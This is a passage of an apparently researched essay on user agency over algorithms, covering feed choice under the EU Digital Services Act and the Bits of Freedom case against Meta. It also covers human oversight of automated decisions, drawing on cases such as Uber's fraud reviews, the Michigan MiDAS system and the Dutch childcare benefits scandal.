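A custom feed also affects people who did not choose it. A post can appear in a feed because it contains a certain keyword, even if its author does not know the feed exists. Whoever writes the feed's rules then decides who sees the post.

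People can write their own feeds, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a personal feed takes effort to set up and more effort to maintain as its owner's interests change. People often open a feed to be entertained, and they may not know what they want until they see it. Choosing a feed that somebody else maintains is much less work. *Paper Skygest* (2026), an account of a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, reports that such a feed can attract sustained use, but that its makers still have to offer something people want.

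By the standard of non-domination, a Bluesky user is better off than a TikTok user with a working "Not Interested" button. The Bluesky user can switch to another feed in seconds if her current feed's creator makes it worse. She still depends on Bluesky to keep supporting custom feeds and on other people to keep making them.

The people who create these feeds are unpaid, and some also pay for servers. The creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to earn more from their feeds than the feeds cost to run. If creators make no profit, users' choice will depend on how long hobbyists stay interested. But creators who profit from advertising may have the same reason to hold people's attention that led users to look for another feed.

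## Making platforms offer a choice by law

A company that sells advertising has little reason to build a control that shortens people's visits, as the chronological feed did in the 2020 election experiment. Meta has nevertheless let Facebook and Instagram users switch to such a feed since March 2022, according to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the Dutch digital rights group's writ against the company. But users had to search several screens for the switch, and the app returned to the ranked feed whenever they reopened it.

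So Meta had built the control and could still decide how useful it was. This is the main reason to think that design needs legal support, which is the argument's fourth premise.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In Europe, institutional support comes mainly from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). Three of its articles deal directly with what users can see and choose.

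- Article 27 covers online platforms in general. They must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to select one and change it at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible where the ranked posts appear.
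- Article 38 covers only very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.
- Article 25 prohibits "dark patterns", which are designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. Nudging remains legal below that threshold, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

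The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create. This duty covers the design of their recommenders, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars.

None of this guarantees that a "Not Interested" button works. The man who is trying to give up gambling is entitled to learn which signals matter most in his feed, but probably not the weights that decide whether one click outweighs his viewing habits. Article 38 entitles him to a feed that does not use a profile of him, but not to a corrected profile. If he likes the cooking videos and only wants the betting to stop, the unprofiled feed would not reflect either preference.

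### A choice that kept resetting

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Bits of Freedom then demanded changes from Meta directly, without success, and in September sued the company in the Amsterdam District Court. It chose a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was holding parliamentary elections on 29 October. Bits of Freedom estimated that 9.9 million people in the Netherlands used Facebook and 8.2 million were active on Instagram.

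The judge went through the apps screen by screen. The table follows the summary in the CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. Reels are the platforms' short videos.

| Screen | How a user could avoid profiling | Accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home (iPhone app and website) | A switch next to "For You" | Yes |
| Instagram home (Android app) | A switch hidden behind the logo | No |
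| Instagram Reels | A switch that was hidden or appeared only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home | A separate menu | No |
| Facebook Reels | No option | No |
| Comments on both platforms | A switch to the latest comments | Yes |

Even where the switch was easy to find, its effect did not last. Closing and reopening the app brought back the profiled feed. According to the writ, users also had to return to that feed to read their direct messages, and choosing chronological comments under one post did not carry over to the next.

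Bits of Freedom argued that users did not really have a choice if Meta kept undoing it, and the judge largely agreed. Users select the unprofiled feed deliberately, and they do not reverse that decision by moving to another part of the app. According to an official Dutch summary of the reasoning, published through Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publication service, a preferred option must by definition last until the user changes it. The judge also held that the resets were a dark pattern because making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue".

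The argument from fatigue seems stronger than the one from the definition, because it explains what is wrong with a reset. A user who wants the chronological feed has to remember to select it at every visit. Whenever she forgets, she gets the profiled feed that Meta prefers, just as if she had chosen it.

On 2 October 2025 the judge gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist and to make the switch easy to reach on the screens that had failed. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

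The judge refused to order "Profiled" labels, pop-ups or fuller disclosure of the ranking parameters in a fast-track case, which leaves a substantial complaint about disclosure untested. Bits of Freedom had said that Meta named only some of its signals, described them vaguely and several clicks away from its terms of service, and did not say how much each one counted.

### How hard it was to add a switch

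The two sides disagreed widely about how long the change would take. Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough, since X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already saved their users' choices and Instagram's own website had an accessible switch. Meta said it needed six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the elections, which were four weeks away. Fabbri (2026) observes in *Ineffective by design* that an order on those terms would have expired before it took effect, and concludes that Meta did not intend to comply.

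Meta then asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for more time, arguing that the changes affected the core of both systems, had to pass privacy and security tests, and needed approval from Apple and Google. The court partly accepted this in *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), issued the day before the election, and suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026.

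Three months was far longer than Bits of Freedom had allowed, but half the shortest time Meta had estimated. It also extended past the election that had made the case urgent.

Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing, as Bits of Freedom recounts in EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). The judges upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because they thought the old maximum was too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's resources. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of noncompliance, and further delay would add no penalty under this order.

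The victory is incomplete because Meta still denies breaking the DSA and intends to argue the point in full proceedings, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The appeal judges did not have to decide whether Meta broke the law, so the view that resetting a feed is illegal rests on one judge's decision in a fast-track case. Meta has since taken the procedural dispute to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri warns that a ruling in the company's favour could bring back the old design.

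The appeal judges also rejected a complaint about the small "v" that opens Instagram's feed menu on iPhones. They found it plausible enough that people recognise the symbol as a dropdown. They may be right, but this is a guess that an experiment could test. After all, many of the YouTube users surveyed by Liu and colleagues did not know about the "Not interested" button.

### Checking that Meta obeyed

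An order to change an app is useful only if somebody can tell whether the app has changed. Bits of Freedom spent months testing Facebook and Instagram, and describes the work in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026).

Meta released the changes in phases. Two months after many users had received them, at least 4 per cent still had the old screens, which the company attributed to bugs and other technical problems. Meta also regularly shows different groups different versions of a screen to see which works best. When testers came across an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it came from an experiment, a fault, or an order that Meta had carried out for only some users. They needed help from ordinary users, lawyers, technical experts and other consumer groups.

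In August 2026 the group concluded that Meta appeared to comply with all the orders, though it still disputed whether the company had done so on time. The conclusion is fairly credible because it favours Meta and comes from an opponent. The case also shows how much the right depends on organisation. A single user who kept being returned to the profiled feed could not have known whether Meta had broken the law or her phone had yet to receive an update.

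The orders protect only people in the Netherlands. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published through Officiële bekendmakingen, that the judge had interpreted existing European rules, not created a stricter national one. A Facebook user in Belgium therefore has the same legal right, but no similar order against Meta backs it there. In March, Bits of Freedom accused the company of continuing to break the law in other European countries. Meta maintains that the matter belongs to the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts. But Fabbri notes that by July 2026 the Commission had not officially interpreted how accessible the switch has to be.

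### Few people leave a default

This effort may matter little if hardly anyone uses the switch. Dutch users still get the profiled feed by default, and people tend to stick with defaults.

Nobody seems to know how many users switch to an unprofiled feed. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often people use this and similar controls. A rough indication comes from X, which Bits of Freedom cited as an example of a platform that remembers the choice. About a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using X's chronological feed before it began. They were active American users who had signed up for a study, so the share among all users may be much lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

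Meta could produce a much better figure by comparing Dutch users, whose choice of feed now lasts, with users in neighbouring countries, if theirs still resets. It could measure what share of the people who try the chronological feed in each place are on it a month later. A much higher Dutch share would mean the resets had been overriding what people wanted. Similar shares would suggest that most people who try the feed don't care to keep it.

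The right to choose a different feed would still have value if few people used it, because people who could switch and decide not to have also exercised agency. But that doesn't apply to someone who would want a different feed if she thought about it, but never does. The default feed matters more to her than the available alternatives.

The European Commission has begun to challenge the defaults themselves. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said Meta had not properly assessed how these features encourage compulsive use. It also said Meta's remedies did not work, because users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and the parental controls helped only parents with enough technical skill, time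 and patience. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

That finding was still preliminary in early December 2026. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If its final decision is against Meta, the Commission could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. On 3 December the Commission made a separate preliminary finding about scam advertisements, set out in its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

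TikTok faces similar accusations. In February the Commission issued a preliminary finding that the app's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false". In November the Commission told the company to change the "For You" feed because of its "rabbit hole effect", and TikTok rejected those findings too (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

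Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and suggests that the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

Defaults may also fail in practice. According to the Commission's own evidence, Meta already turns on some time-management tools by default for teenagers, who dismiss them. People tend to keep a default when changing it takes effort or when they have no particular wish to change it, but a default does little to stop somebody who wants the next video now and can get it with one tap. Turning off autoplay may work better than a reminder because the user then has to act to continue, though the setting that turns it back on would need watching as closely as Meta's feed switch did.

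These remedies differ in how they affect agency. A feed that pauses gives the user a moment to decide, and if she can restore autoplay, the decision remains hers. A recommender less focused on engagement could well benefit her, but officials and engineers would have chosen the new ranking for her.

### One more ranking chosen by someone else

The same complaint applies to the chronological feed. It favours accounts that post often and posts that appear shortly before the user looks, and a profiled feed can still influence it through the accounts she follows.

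Article 38 of the DSA requires an option without profiling, but this need not be a chronological feed. A list of the country's most popular posts could arguably satisfy it. The platform chooses the alternative and can make it unattractive. Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's unprofiled feeds came with a different interface that lacked essential functions. The appeal judges left this complaint aside because the group had not attached a claim to it, so it is still unclear how bad an alternative can be and remain legal.

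Some rankings chosen by others are worse for agency than others, though. A user of a chronological feed can state its rule in a sentence. She knows that unfollowing a noisy account will remove its posts, and she can check this within a day without relying on the company's disclosures. Few people could do the same with a profiled feed. On the checklist of conditions for meaningful agency, the chronological feed does well on knowledge and fairly well on effect, even for a user who had no part in designing it.

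The weakness of Article 38 is that it gives users so little choice. It does not entitle them to a feed ranked by their stated interests, or to one that prioritizes opposing opinions. Bluesky's users have a much wider choice because the company opened its network to rankings made by others. The DSA's articles on recommenders do not require Meta or TikTok to do the same.

### When the ranking creates liability

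Companies may soon have a financial reason to care who chooses the ranking. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) explains a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in two joined cases. One was about pornographic websites that did too little to keep children out, and the other was about Coyote, a French app that warns drivers of police checks.

European law has long protected services that merely store what users post. These services are not liable for illegal material as long as they don't know about it and remove it once they do. Hof imagines a false accusation of fraud that a platform's software spreads to a hundred thousand people when it might otherwise have reached forty. Under the old understanding, the victim could have the post taken down but could not get damages from the platform for the extra views.

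The Court held that a company can control content without knowing about it. The company may lose the protection if its algorithm determines how posts circulate and in what order of priority, and does so in the interest of the company or its service. It would then also lose its protection against orders to monitor everything users post.

Platforms could respond by giving users more control over ranking, so that the order of posts reflects the user's interest and not the company's. It is unclear whether judges would accept this, since a user who picks from a menu is still using rules that the company wrote. Platforms could also delete anything that looks legally risky, which would leave users with more control over fewer posts. Hof, who is not a lawyer but consulted one, stresses that the judgment imposes nothing by itself, and that national courts and regulators will decide how broadly to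 interpret it.

The judgment fits open networks like Bluesky especially poorly, because the Court assumed one operator with one algorithm. On Bluesky, one company may store a post while a hobbyist's feed shows it to thousands of people. If courts held hobbyists liable for what their feeds spread, few would keep running them without pay.

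## Giving a human reviewer real power

Choosing between feeds does not help someone whose loan, job or benefit depends on a decision prepared by software. For such decisions, European law relies heavily on human oversight, in which someone who works for the organisation using the software reviews its output. For example, a bank clerk might look over a credit score before refusing a loan, or an official might check a list of suspicious benefit claims before anyone stops the payments.

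Human oversight differs from contestability, which is the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision and get it changed. The reviewer answers to an employer and may never speak to the person whose case they review. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional's judgement rather than on whether the person judged can understand and question it.

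Human oversight does not replace a Child Benefit claimant's own say in her case, but it still helps her, because a complaint achieves little if the official who receives it cannot change the decision. Claimants who never complain depend entirely on someone inside the department noticing the mistake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common models of human involvement. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. An official in the loop could have stopped one mother's payment from being suspended by mistake, while an official over the loop might have noticed only that an unusual number of mothers were phoning.

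### Confirming instead of deciding

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person formally makes the decision but in practice confirms what the software has produced.

One of Wagner's examples uses the same kind of data as the Child Benefit match. Police run software on airline passenger records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals, and officers then search the people it flags. Officers can in theory ignore a flag, but EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Police also use the searches to test the software's predictions, which gives them a reason to search everyone it flags. Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead rests on conversations with people familiar with the practice, so it is less certain than the 12-second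 figure.

Facebook's content moderators had a similar job when Wagner wrote. Software chose which posts they saw, they had a few seconds for each, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Drivers of partly automated cars have the opposite problem, because they have nothing to do until an emergency. They then need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, by which time the accident has usually happened.

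Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation.

| Criterion | Sign that the person only confirms |
|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer has very little time for each case |
| Qualification | The reviewer lacks the training for the task |
| Liability | The reviewer carries heavy legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | The reviewer gets little help with exhausting or disturbing work |
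| Adaptation | The reviewer has to adapt to the system, not the other way round |
| Information | The reviewer cannot see everything relevant to the case |
| Agency | The reviewer lacks the authority to change the result, or hardly ever does so |

The criterion of liability addresses Wagner's concern about liability that exceeds the reviewer's power, which suggests that the organisation employs her to take the blame. He agrees that people with more agency should accept more liability.

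The criterion of agency is harder to apply. A reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software may be approving its decisions without checking them, or the software may be accurate. Frequent disagreement is not strong evidence of careful review either. Suppose that software accuses 1,000 people of fraud, of whom 100 are innocent, and that two reviewers each reject 50 of the accusations, or 5 per cent. One chooses at random and clears about five innocent people, while the other studies the files and clears 45. An organisation can tell these reviewers apart only if it finds out which accusations were wrong, for instance by asking independent staff to reinvestigate a sample.

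### What European law demands

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Because Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have a reason to add a person to the process. Wagner notes that a company could do this to escape both the restriction and the duty to explain automated decisions. Europe's data protection regulators anticipated this in their guidelines on the article, which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the available data.

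In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice blocked another way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

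Since the SCHUFA ruling, a bank employee's signature no longer settles who made the decision, and a court has to ask how much the outcome depended on the score. Otherwise, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision.

The European Commission has proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a more permissive rule. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) criticises this change. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still settle the final law with the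 European Parliament.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

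Even then, courts may struggle to tell whether automation bias has affected a decision. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the implications of the law's explicit mention of the bias. A reviewer can compare a recruitment system's accuracy with what its supplier promised. Fairness is harder to assess because the reviewer has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. To show that relying on the system led the reviewer to the wrong decision, someone would first have to establish what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that for an important group of tasks there is no stable answer.

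The Platform Work Directive is more concrete but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough trained people to oversee their systems, and must give those people the authority to overrule the software without being punished for it.

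A reviewer may have the time, the file and the formal authority to reject a fraud accusation, yet still approve it because her manager counts rejections against her. The protection from punishment addresses this problem, which Wagner's criteria mostly leave out.

### The fraud team in Cracow

The best-known test of what counts as a token gesture came in March 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases brought by drivers for ride-hailing companies, two against Uber and one against Ola.

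Ola's case was simpler because its software made a decision entirely automatically, deducting money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind these deductions, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the judgment as the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

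Uber, by contrast, said that people had made its decisions. It had closed the drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, which ended their income from Uber. According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the first ruling, Uber said that software detected possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Uber said it closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. The District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

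The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber said that staff in its risk team in Cracow, Poland, had investigated every case by hand. But nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had used a conversation with a temporarily blocked driver to decide whether to make the block permanent. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

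The appeal judges found only that Uber had failed to prove its Cracow team did more than approve everything the software flagged, not that the team had in fact done so. The two rulings therefore differ largely in what each court accepted as proof. The District Court relied on a description of the procedure, while the appeal judges wanted evidence of its results. The stricter approach seems right, since only Uber had the records.

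Uber required two employees to agree, but two colleagues who read the same fraud signal under the same protocol, without hearing from the driver, are likely to make the same mistakes. The requirement could have been a strong safeguard if they had judged independently. If each then had an even chance of recognising a false accusation, at least one would recognise it three times out of four. The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, generally requiring two people to verify a match separately.

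Because the human review was symbolic, the court treated the decisions as solely automated, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where one of the drivers' lawyers works, stresses that this overturned the earlier ruling on human review. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that Uber also could not cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold the relevant information. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a commentary on the three judgments the court issued that day, Metikoš (2023) notes that the judges largely granted the drivers' requests for information from both companies.

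### Suspending first and reviewing later

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions the company made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that no human had reviewed the decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

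The regulator objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and to temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber disputes this and has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers it temporarily suspended for suspected fraud.

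Even if Uber is right about the permanent decisions, a review that begins after a suspension does not protect the driver from losing income in the meantime. HMRC likewise stopped Child Benefit when it opened an enquiry. An organisation may sometimes have to act before a review, for instance when a driver seems dangerous to passengers, but a suspected detour to inflate a fare is less urgent. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide on temporary suspensions too.

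The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. This shows that a regulator can get a company to change its procedure, but not whether the people now involved catch mistakes.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Many laws assume that human reviewers will correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) also concludes from the survey that a reviewer who is supposed to correct a system's output may legitimise it instead.

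Green's survey covers what policies require, so the case against oversight also depends on experiments with reviewers. In one of the largest, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to decide whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI system. Participants advised by a generic system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those advised by a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

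The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission. In this experiment, a better recommendation helped more than having a professional review a bad one.

Discrimination is hard to recognise one case at a time, because any one rejected woman may have been the weaker candidate. A wrong medical reading ought to be easier for a specialist to spot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

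| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a misleading suggestion. The sample is small, and radiologists might take more care with real patients than in an experiment. But they were doing work they are highly trained for, unlike many reviewers.

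Michigan provides evidence from outside the laboratory. The state's MiDAS software, used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that when the state re-examined the accusations, it found that 85 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong in the 40,195 cases software alone had decided. The figure was 44 per cent in another 22,589 cases in which staff had taken some part.

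Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. If it explains even part of the gap, the reviewers spared many people a false accusation. They also approved nearly 10,000 false accusations.

Reviewers can also err by ignoring a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of judges in Kentucky who used a tool that estimated defendants' risk. The judges adjusted their decisions to the tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. They clearly had the authority to disagree with it, but disagreeing out of habit catches errors no better than habitual agreement does.

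### Who takes the blame

Even if reviewers miss so many errors, an organisation may still have a reason to employ them, because they can take the blame when the system fails. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

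A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

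Vasquez was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and a company that gives someone this job can expect their attention to wander. Calling her careless is accurate, but it leaves out the decisions about braking and staffing that made her attention the last protection Herzberg had.

Wagner finds the same imbalance in border searches. Police officers are personally liable for their mistakes, while no framework existed for holding the software's developers liable for theirs. He recommends looking at aviation, where an EU regulation calls for a "just culture". Under this principle, front-line staff are not punished for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. Pilots and controllers can then report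 errors without fear, which allows airlines and regulators to correct the causes.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits reviewers of benefit claims or drivers' accounts less neatly, because the public rarely learns their names and a missed error mainly harms the claimant or driver. Their presence can still protect the organisation. Uber's risk team protected the company for two years, between the ruling that accepted the team's work as meaningful and the later one that called it symbolic.

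### When review works

Software fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and sometimes only a person with other information can notice the failure. This is a reason to keep human oversight, even though the evidence so far might suggest abandoning it and concentrating on better software.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use software that scores the risk to a child. A technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

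Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they could recognise implausible scores because they had spoken to the person reporting the problem and could look up the family's records. The radiologists in the experiment had only an image and a suggestion about it. The Cracow team, as far as the court could tell, had a fraud signal but had not spoken to the driver. Access to independent information probably explains the results better than how conscientious each group was.

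*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, offers some support. It measured how fairly shortlists treated men and women, using a ratio on which higher scores are fairer. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters reviewed the recommendations and chose from them, so the reviewers corrected part of the bias. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813, so review did not quite undo the harm of starting from a biased list.

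The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves. Being able to look for people the software had left out may explain why these recruiters did better than the professionals who followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. The study does not prove that working in this order would help elsewhere.

Organisations can also change when reviewers see a recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made users think before relying on AI advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who chooses software based on reviewers' preferences may end up with a version that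 helps them catch fewer mistakes.

It also makes sense to spend reviewers' time where software is weakest. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a German research institute on the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A clerk who has to approve a thousand applications a day has no time to telephone an applicant about a gap in her income, but could do so with an hour for each of twenty borderline applications. Software can also misjudge cases it rates as clear, so reviewers need to see a random sample of those too.

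HMRC's pilot included a payroll check that combined independent information, experienced staff and review before the harm occurred. HMRC later dropped the check from the start of the process.

The decision to drop it is easier to understand given that claimants bore the consequences of the errors. Dedyaev argues that welfare systems tend to drift towards control because agencies can easily count the money they save and the violations they detect, while false accusations harm claimants. In Michigan, a single administrative decision put MiDAS into operation, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. HMRC could have kept paying each claimant until an official had checked the match against her tax records. Each day of delay would then have cost the department money, giving it a financial reason to hire people who could do the check.

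## Letting the people affected contest a decision

Even if HMRC had kept its payroll check, the check would have missed some errors, because a mother without a job does not appear in payroll records. She knows she never moved abroad, so the correction has to start with her. Contestability, or being able to challenge a decision and get it changed, takes four steps.

1. The person learns that an organisation used a system to make or prepare the decision.
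2. She gets an explanation that helps her find the mistake.
3. She reaches somebody with the power to change the result.
4. The organisation carries the correction through to the other records and offices that relied on the mistake.

If four in five people got through each of four steps, only about two in five would get through all of them. If explanations were so good that everyone got through that step, the share would rise to just over half. An organisation can therefore spend heavily on one step and still leave many people stuck at another.

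### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded repayments that put many deep in debt.

Part of the cause was a model that scored applications for fraud risk. Nouws explains in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, that the model learned from past applications in which ordinary errors and omissions counted as fraud. A badly completed form could therefore look like dishonesty. The model also relied heavily on attributes such as foreign-sounding names.

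Officials could not properly question the scores because they had no information about how the model had produced them. Other parts of the organisation controlled the data. Politicians wanted a tough approach after an outcry in 2013 over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and the tax office, under its reading of the law, reclaimed the whole allowance even for small mistakes. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 therefore owed the full €10,000.

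This could happen without the model. Some of the families who later became central to the affair came under suspicion because they had all used the same childminding agency, and a fraud team stopped their allowances as a group.

Appeals failed at several steps. Parents did not know they had a risk score. Some who asked for their files got pages that the tax office had largely blacked out. For those who reached a judge, the courts shared the tax office's reading of the law, so a parent who proved that her mistake was trivial could still lose. A better explanation of the decision would not have helped her, because the problem was the rule itself.

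Parliament could have changed the rule, but according to Nouws it was preoccupied with fraud and too optimistic about automation. When some members asked about the policy's effects, the government obstructed them.

### Who broke the pattern

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began representing families from the childminding agency in 2014. Because her clients had all used the same agency, she could compare their letters and see that the tax office had not judged each family individually. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 of these families.

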